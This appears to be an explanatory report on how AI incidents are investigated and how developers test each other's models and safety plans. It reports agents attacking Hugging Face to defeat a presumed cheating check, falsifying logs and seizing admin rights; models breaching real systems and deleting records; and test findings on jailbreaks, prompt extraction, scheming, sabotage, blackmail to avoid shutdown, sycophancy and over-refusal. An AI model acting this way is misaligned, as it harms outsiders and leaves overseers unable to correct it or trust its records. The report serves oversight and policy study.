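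*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents were trying to do. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed an automated marker would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

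OpenAI had started these runs itself, so they were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but hundreds of agents spent days on projects that nobody had authorised. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. The incident is consistent with METR's conclusion in May that agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation, but that conclusion is little reassurance if nobody is investigating.

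### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for another nonprofit, Redwood Research. OpenAI at first gave the three two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen that way show how the attackers behaved but are a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. The investigators said so in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

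Wijk and colleagues then checked whether the set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but because many transcripts had small gaps, they had only a little over 90% of that activity. Any auditor could use the same method to test whether one record is complete by checking it against another.

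The three investigators had six days and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from the company. Sol wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart and described an agent's plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. The investigators caught no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any. They could have reduced the risk of missing one by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model.

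The other 95% were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not rerun it under different conditions to test their explanations. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to asking which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test had contributed to the incident. The investigators could not assess whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would be effective. The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in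 training since May, and that they went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July.

According to The Decoder, METR had wanted incident inquiries to go much further, tracing misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. In the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators did this, publishing within a month of agreeing its terms.

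The investigators' 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account (Fortune, 2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before it came out, and checking it was outside their scope, so their report does not confirm it.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators kept the right to say whether the redactions mattered, and reported that none did except where noted. More worryingly, they wrote that they had been "consciously aware" that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is convincing because it draws on two large sets of records that they could compare. But readers had to rely on OpenAI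 alone to explain why its training had produced such agents and how well the company had responded.

In a letter that Capitol Releases (2026) reproduced, a senator asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access, and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. His testimony covered an incident that METR had been able to study only on OpenAI's terms.

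### Anthropic's incidents and a revised explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own test records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and so had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

In all four, the models' instructions wrongly said that they had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.

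In July Anthropic said that these incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It based this largely on the models' chains of thought, which repeatedly described the situation as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

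Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a revised explanation that was less flattering than its first. The revision also shows why it mattered that the investigators at OpenAI had no working copy of the main model. They had the agents' stated reasons but could not test whether those reasons explained the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also checked which of its current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in one mode of its programming tool would have blocked two. A new set of monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst of the three. Replaying real failures is a sensible test, but three cases is a very small sample. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, a safeguard that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of similar cases, since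 one that catches only 37% has about a 5% chance of catching three in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Developers can also tune a safeguard to failures they already know about.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 task, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were still willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how far this predicts real behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

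Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that during the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share their work.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry into the four incidents from its own records. The inquiry runs for eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These are far better terms than six days and a fixed list of questions. But METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge how the terms worked in practice.

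### How aviation investigates accidents

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI had done. Fortune reported the comparison in September and called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, decides what to examine after an air accident and can issue subpoenas. It relies heavily on engineers from manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts, because no agency could know every aircraft as well as its makers do, but the board alone determines the probable cause. Investigators can therefore depend on a company's expertise without giving up their independence. METR's position is weaker because a developer can choose the dates and the questions, and can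 decline to invite METR back after the next incident.

METR obtained its strongest publication rights so far for its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It could disclose that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The NTSB, by contrast, can publish its conclusions without a manufacturer's consent.

Aviation companies also have a reason to be candid. The board investigates to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame, and US law bars people suing for damages from using its reports as evidence. An AI developer that opens its records to METR has no comparable protection, so its lawyers have good reason to keep the inquiry narrow. If a law compelled access without adding such protection, investigators might get more documents, but staff might be less frank in interviews.

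The board's final reports commonly take a year or more, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period. But the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month. METR has proposed a similar process, with a quick, narrow inquiry followed by a search for the root cause.

Airliners carry flight recorders that can survive a crash, but OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified entries. The investigators found no successful attempt to erase evidence on a larger scale, but they could not rule one out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the following day. Developers can fix this without a new law by sending each agent's logs, as it works, to storage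 that no agent can reach.

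## When one developer tests another's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models using safety tests they had built for their own. Zeff reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025) that the companies hoped to find blind spots in their own testing. They published the results on 27 August. The models are now several generations old, so the scores don't describe current ones, but the exchange is still the clearest worked example of a cross-lab test.

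### How the companies set it up

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with the four models that then powered ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The Claude models could answer with or without this step, and OpenAI usually turned it on.

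OpenAI tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software send questions to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe how the companies had trained their models to behave, not what a customer could have got from the finished product.

OpenAI (2025) said it was looking for the kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, not estimating how often such behaviour would occur in real use. It made few changes to its tests for the comparison and warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

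### Obeying the right instructions

A business that builds a product on a model gives the model standing instructions, which should outrank anything a user types. To test this, OpenAI put a password in those instructions and tried to get models to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In one failure, Opus 4 recognised the trick, reasoned that it should not reveal the password, and then quoted it while explaining its decision.

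The Claude models also did best when a user spent several turns coaxing the model to break its instructions, slightly ahead of o3. But human testers had found these conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. This gives Claude an advantage. Suppose each of two models is vulnerable to its own random 10% of possible attacks. If testers collect 100 attacks that beat the first model, it will resist none of them and the second will resist about 90. If the testers had collected attacks that beat the second model, the scores would be reversed. OpenAI's collection was much less lopsided, but the company said it had expected Claude to do well for this reason.

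Some of the responses counted as failures to follow instructions were good behaviour. One set of instructions required the models to speak only in poems, but when a user described a medical emergency, every model gave plain advice instead.

### Jailbreaks and marking errors

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and asked each in about 20 ways, such as in another language or with distracting instructions added. An automated grader scored the harmfulness of each answer. OpenAI's main measure was the average score on the most harmful tenth of the attempts.

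GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly scored worst. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of that gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria and advice to apply them equally to everyone, and the grader failed it. Sonnet 4 gave similar advice but opened with a blunt refusal, and the grader passed it. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models.

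Averaging only the worst-marked tenth of answers would have magnified the marker's errors. Suppose the marker wrongly calls 40 safe answers out of 1,200 completely harmful. This lowers the average for all the answers by about three percentage points. But if real failures are rare, all 40 will be among the 120 answers with the worst marks, and they will lower that group's average by 33 points.

OpenAI did find one weakness in Claude that marking errors do not explain. Both Claude models would answer some forbidden questions if the user asked about the past. When asked which tactics had historically been most effective for promoting racism, they listed them, while o3 and o4-mini refused. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since a history teacher might give much the same answer. OpenAI had also chosen questions on subjects that its own policies prohibit, so it was judging Claude by OpenAI's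 rules rather than Anthropic's.

In another test, OpenAI told the models to act as maths tutors who guide students without giving away the answer. o3 and o4-mini did very well, but so did Sonnet 4 with its reasoning turned off, and it beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. Of the two best models, Sonnet 4 tended to believe users who said the rules had changed, while o3 gave in more often to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a request to help a blind student. In the most effective prompt, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, which fooled all but one of the models.

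OpenAI's models also accept a separate message from a product's developer. With this message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. Leaving them out made the comparison fairer but understated how well OpenAI's models would follow instructions in a real product.

### Wrong answers and refusals to answer

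OpenAI tested how often the models hallucinate, or present false information as fact. It asked them for details about real people and for short answers to hard factual questions, without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On the test about people, they made few false statements, but o3 gave more than twice as many completely correct answers as they did, and GPT-4o did best.

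On the short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the first gives 15 wrong answers and the second gives 50. The cautious model is safer for someone checking a drug dose, while the other may be more useful to someone who can easily verify its answers.

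Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. When they answered the music questions, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. OpenAI pointed out that all the models do extremely well on such questions when they can search the web, so the test shows little about ordinary use.

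### Tempting the models to scheme

OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research had built 13 scenarios in which a model could gain by misbehaving and then lying about it. In one, an agent faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times with each model and averaged the rates of scheming. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages. o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning schemed more often, and Opus 4 schemed less with its reasoning turned off. OpenAI found almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

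An average scheming rate can hide differences between scenarios. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other twelve averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model rarely or never schemed. By the 3/n rule, a model that never schemed in 100 runs of a scenario could still have a rate of about 3%.

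OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. If this gave the Claude models an advantage, their similar scores could mean that they were somewhat more prone to scheming. Scenarios developed against Claude would have helped to test this possibility.

When o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning usually included the plan openly, whereas Opus 4's often avoided words associated with deception even as the model deceived, which would make Opus 4 harder to monitor. Models from both companies sometimes concluded that they were being tested, and OpenAI acknowledged that this made their behaviour harder to interpret.

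### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of interactions with the models, and researchers wrote fictional scenarios that gave the models opportunities to do harm. An investigator agent also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns each.

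| Behaviour | OpenAI's models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bioweapons and planning attacks; o3 was much less willing | Opus 4 resisted more, but not always; Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Some in all; among the worst cases, GPT-4.1 | Some in both; among the worst cases, Opus 4 |
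| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | All attempted it when given a clear opportunity and a strong motive | The same |
| Reporting serious crimes by its own organisation | Occasional | Occasional; Opus 4 did so most often, by a small margin |
| Secretly sabotaging a task | Succeeded less often; o4-mini was relatively effective for its general ability | Succeeded more often, mainly because they were more capable agents |
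| Refusing inappropriately in extreme cases | o3: about 4% | Sonnet 4: under 1% |

The most worrying sycophancy involved simulated users with delusions. Some models pushed back at first but later endorsed what the users believed.

The misuse results are relevant to the biology example. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often helped after little more than a direct request, so their training to refuse was weak under these conditions. This does not show that a novice could have made a weapon with their help, since the answers might have been wrong or incomplete.

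Anthropic judged o3 better aligned overall than its own Opus 4. Its researchers were not acutely concerned that any of the models would carry out high-stakes sabotage or escape human control. They were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

### How far to trust the comparison

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring, and might have favoured answers written in Claude's style. Most of the tests also gave the models tools through plain text instead of the method OpenAI recommends, which may have put its reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests relied on writing the start of a model's reply for it, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

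The companies also had unequal access to each other's chains of thought, which matters most for the tests of deception. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, but OpenAI's public API did not show outsiders the full reasoning of o3 or o4-mini. Anthropic therefore had to judge those models mainly by their responses and actions.

Findings that went against the tester's own bias or interest are the most credible. Anthropic rated o3 above Opus 4 even though a Claude model did much of the grading and the setup may have handicapped o3. Findings that both companies reached with different tests are also fairly strong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found the same two models the easiest to jailbreak.

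OpenAI's o4-mini did well on the company's own jailbreak tests, which mostly disguised a forbidden request, but it often complied when Anthropic's simulated users made such requests openly, especially when its standing instructions were permissive. A developer that ran only the jailbreak tests could have concluded that o4-mini was much more robust than it was.

The companies could have made the comparison fairer by contributing equal numbers of attacks developed against each model, and by having people mark a sample of the answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software for future rounds and said government institutes were well placed to help.

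### What a rival can and cannot find

Besides skilled staff, a rival brings tests it has spent years building. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable and reported that the evaluations were straightforward to run. A rival can also compare the results with those of its own models, which helps show whether a problem is common to the industry or specific to one company.

A developer testing another's models may also look for problems that the other has neglected. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first published evaluations of sycophancy when it released GPT-5 that August. Anthropic's tests that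 summer covered sycophancy directly, so they might have caught the April update if Anthropic had been able to run them before OpenAI released it.

There is less evidence that the exchange uncovered anything new to either company. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. According to Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's findings had helped it learn about its own models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. Both statements are polite and unspecific, and neither company published a list of the findings that surprised it or the changes it made as a result.

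OpenAI also answered the criticism by pointing to GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in the exchange because OpenAI had not yet released it. Readers again had to rely mostly on OpenAI for the claim that it had fixed the problems. Repeating the same tests on GPT-5 would have been a simple way to check.

A rival with access only to a developer's public models learns nothing about its internal versions, decisions or security, and little about how it trained its models. METR discovered the possible pressure on Claude's chain of thought by asking Anthropic about its training. A competitor could ask the same question, but the developer would have more reason to refuse, because training details are among the secrets competitors most want.

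### Reasons to be harsh or lenient

A company that finds fault with a competitor's model may win some of the competitor's customers, so it has a motive to exaggerate. There is some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not exaggerate when they tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI explained that its grader had scored Claude unfairly, and Anthropic ranked an OpenAI model above its own.

Leniency is harder to rule out. Each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, so each could expect harsh treatment in return for a harsh report. Both also benefited from looking responsible. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and make it harder for smaller ones to compete, without making their products much safer. The results published in 2025 contain too many unflattering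 findings to look like mutual certification, but each company chose which tests to run and report. Registering the tests with an outside body beforehand would make it much harder to leave out an embarrassing result.

In August, before the results of the safety tests appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's programmers had allegedly violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. According to TechBriefly, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

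Safety testers and competitors can use the same access for different purposes. A competitor can use many of a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A tester who sends thousands of questions about dangerous subjects could look much like a competitor doing this. If safety testing depends on an ordinary customer account, a commercial dispute can also end it suddenly. A contract and a "clean team", like those used in mergers, could protect both sides.

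### Attempts to repeat the exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round by early December 2026, though they came close to arranging one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Citing that reporting, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* says the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026. It would not have covered unreleased models. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data.

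These terms would have dealt with some of the worries about copying but still left out internal models, which was the largest gap in the 2025 exchange. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of an internal OpenAI model, which tests limited to commercial models would not have covered.

Ehsan, relaying another outlet's summary, says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests lawyers may have worried about liability. If a rival warns a developer in writing that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". This explanation is plausible, but Ehsan offers no direct evidence for it. The same liability would make a rival's warning hard to ignore, which is a good argument for requiring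 the tests of every developer instead of leaving them voluntary.

Developers can also test competitors' public models without any agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, follows up Anthropic's earlier experiments on models from across the industry. It describes four further kinds of failure in AI agents, among them sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic has also released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*). The developer of the tested model cannot veto such testing or negotiate its scope, but the testers usually have to work with the product's filters on, and they cannot examine a model before its release.

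In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. A shared body could employ testers who do not work for a competitor, which would make it easier to show them unreleased models, but it would still depend on the companies whose models it tested.

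## When one developer reviews another's safety plan

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a formal review of another's safety framework, risk report or safety case. President Trump said in September that the companies joining the White House accord would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. However, the steps the article describes are internal reviews and outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but did not examine each other's plans.

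A safety plan contains information that no test of a public model can reveal. In the biology example, testers might find that the product refuses every dangerous question. In its plan, the developer explains what it will do if the refusals stop working, how quickly it can replace the filter, and who can delay a launch. A rival's safety staff might notice if any of this is unrealistic.

### How a review could run

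Suppose Developer A asks Developer B to review the biology section of its risk report before a launch. They should first agree on the claims B will judge and the scale it will use, so that neither can change the question after seeing the evidence. METR's three ratings (rigour, adequacy of information, agreement) would work for this.

A would then hand over the unredacted section, the error rates of its filters, a sample of test transcripts and its records of who approved what. It would withhold the model's weights, prices, customers' names and launch dates, which B does not need. Some evidence, such as whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception, is harder to separate from trade secrets. An independent chair, perhaps from a nonprofit evaluator, could read the training records and tell B only whether such a penalty existed and how strong it was.

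B's reviewers should be a clean team of perhaps four people from its safety staff, who agree not to move into product or training work for some months afterwards. They would read the material on A's premises and report to the chair instead of their own managers. A could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest but could not pick the team.

B's team would then send A a draft. A might get ten working days to correct errors and supply missing evidence, after which the reviewers could drop or soften an objection, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. A should not be able to delay publication by failing to answer. The published version would include B's rating of each claim, any unresolved objections, A's reply, and a description of what B saw and what A withheld. Details that could help someone make a weapon would go only to A and a government institute.

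The two companies must also decide beforehand what happens if B finds something alarming. If B can only write a report, A could ignore it and launch immediately. Letting B block the launch would give a competitor control over A's business, which A would never accept and a court might not either. One compromise is to require the chair to inform A's board and a government institute, but leave the decision with A.

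### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

The best-documented system in which companies in a dangerous industry review one another is in American nuclear power. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there caught it in time, but the lesson never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979 the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check one another's plants, and every American company that ran a reactor joined.

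Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its permanent staff and people on loan from other operators, such as a shift supervisor or a maintenance manager. For about two weeks they watch crews in the control room, follow repair jobs and compare what people do with what the procedures require. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. The company has to say how it will fix each problem, and the next team checks whether it did.

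INPO keeps the reports and ratings confidential, though the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can read the reports. INPO does this because it believes staff will speak more freely to visitors who will not publish what they hear. But it also means that people who live near a plant cannot learn its rating.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* explains how INPO used ratings to put pressure on companies without publishing them. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's latest ratings by name. They learned how the others had done only at this meeting, and the heads of the worst plants had to sit among colleagues who knew that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Poor ratings also carried a financial penalty, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires INPO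 membership and considers ratings when it sets premiums.

Pressure from peers was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's senior managers, and its top executives left soon afterwards. INPO's criticism had much effect only after the regulator had closed the plant, though Rees treats the case as evidence of INPO's power.

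The industry's record improved greatly. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The average plant produced less than 60% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and nearly 90% by 2000. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare against, and the NRC tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants in the same years. Some of the later gain in output came from changes in the electricity market, according to a 2012 study by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram. INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had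 developed over several years without INPO's visitors or federal inspectors catching it.

The chemical industry provides a contrast. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 study that members cut pollution no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. The two cases suggest that review by peers can help when inspectors visit and a poor result has consequences, but that a shared code alone does little.

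### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1980 most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia could help one in Pennsylvania run its reactor better without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, sell similar products to the same people, and the details of a safety measure can reveal how a company trains its models. INPO survived when some electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, so competition does not necessarily end this kind of cooperation. But electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, and nuclear operators have fewer secrets that would help a competitor win business than AI companies do.

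The law also makes nuclear operators share the cost of an accident. If damage from one reactor exceeds its owner's insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, currently more than $100 million per reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement, though they do suffer somewhat from each other's failures. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, for example, brought scrutiny of the whole industry. But a developer may also gain customers when a rival has a scandal. An accident that killed many people would probably hurt every developer, while a leak of private conversations might hurt only one.

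INPO's reviewers could compare a nuclear plant with dozens of others that did much the same work with slowly changing equipment. Frontier developers change their models every few months and don't agree on how to measure many of the dangers. There are also only a handful of developers, so the same companies would keep reviewing each other.

The AI industry also has no equivalent of the NRC. Peach Bottom's owner could ignore INPO until the NRC used its power to close the plant. An AI developer that ignored a rival's review might face nothing worse than bad press.

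### Trading leniency for leniency

A reviewer from a rival company could abuse the role by passing what it learned to its own engineers, or by sabotaging a launch with an objection that would take two months to answer. It could also be too lenient. Clean teams reduce the first risk. Publishing the objections reduces the second, because other experts can judge whether the objections were serious. Neither measure does much about leniency, which is hard to detect.

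Suppose two developers review each other every six months, and each has one real fault for the other to find. A strict review costs the reviewed company $6 million in delay and bad press. It brings the reviewer $2 million in new customers and a reputation for rigour. With a lenient review, neither company gains or loses money.

| | B reviews strictly | B reviews leniently |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews strictly** | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A gains 2, B loses 6 |
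| **A reviews leniently** | A loses 6, B gains 2 | Neither gains or loses |

If they met only once, each would be strict, because strictness earns $2 million more whatever the other does. Over many rounds, each can instead be lenient for as long as the other is. A company that breaks this pattern gains $2 million now, but both are strict from then on, and it loses $4 million in every later round. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before it, those later losses add up to 4d/(1 − d). Leniency therefore holds whenever

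4d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which means d ≥ 1/3

A company that expects to be in business in six months will value the next round far more than a third as much as this one, so the two can become lenient with each other without ever discussing it. The frank results of 2025 are only mildly reassuring, because a single exchange gives the companies little time to learn that harshness works against them.

Drawing reviewers at random from six companies helps a little. A company that reviews a rival harshly then has a one-in-five chance of getting that rival as its next reviewer. If only those two companies start reviewing each other harshly, the threshold for d rises from 1/3 to about 0.71, which patient companies would still meet.

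A better remedy is to make leniency costly. Suppose an independent auditor re-examines a third of the reviews, and a reviewer found to have missed an obvious fault loses $12 million in penalties and reputation. Each lenient review costs the reviewer $4 million on average, so two lenient companies do no better than two strict ones. A shared accident could have the same effect. If each missed fault adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs every company $100 million, two missed faults also cost each company $4 million on average. Nuclear operators believed they faced roughly this kind of shared risk. INPO's own staff also led the visits and set the ratings, so the visiting managers had little opportunity to trade leniency.

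### Clauses that depend on a rival's safeguards

Some developers already have a reason to study each other's safety plans, because they have tied their own commitments to what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

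OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most carefully limited. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its May 2025 version, since replaced, Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would be small in such a case, and promised to press the US government to regulate. Meta's framework counts a model as critically dangerous only if a disaster would not happen without that model.

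If a terrorist can get the same help from another product, a strict filter on one company's product may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the weaker product, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. This reasoning fails more clearly for accidents, because a second model that also gives bad medical advice exposes more people to it.

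Small increases in risk can also add up. If six companies in turn each raise total risk by 5%, and each increase is insignificant under that company's own framework, total risk rises by 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

Developers can also misjudge each other, because many safeguards are invisible from outside. Suppose developer A tests developer B's product and gets dangerous answers to 10 of 100 questions. A concludes that B's protection is weak and relaxes its own. But B may rely on account bans that would stop a real attacker after a few attempts. A peer review would show A those bans and could keep A from relaxing its safeguards by mistake.

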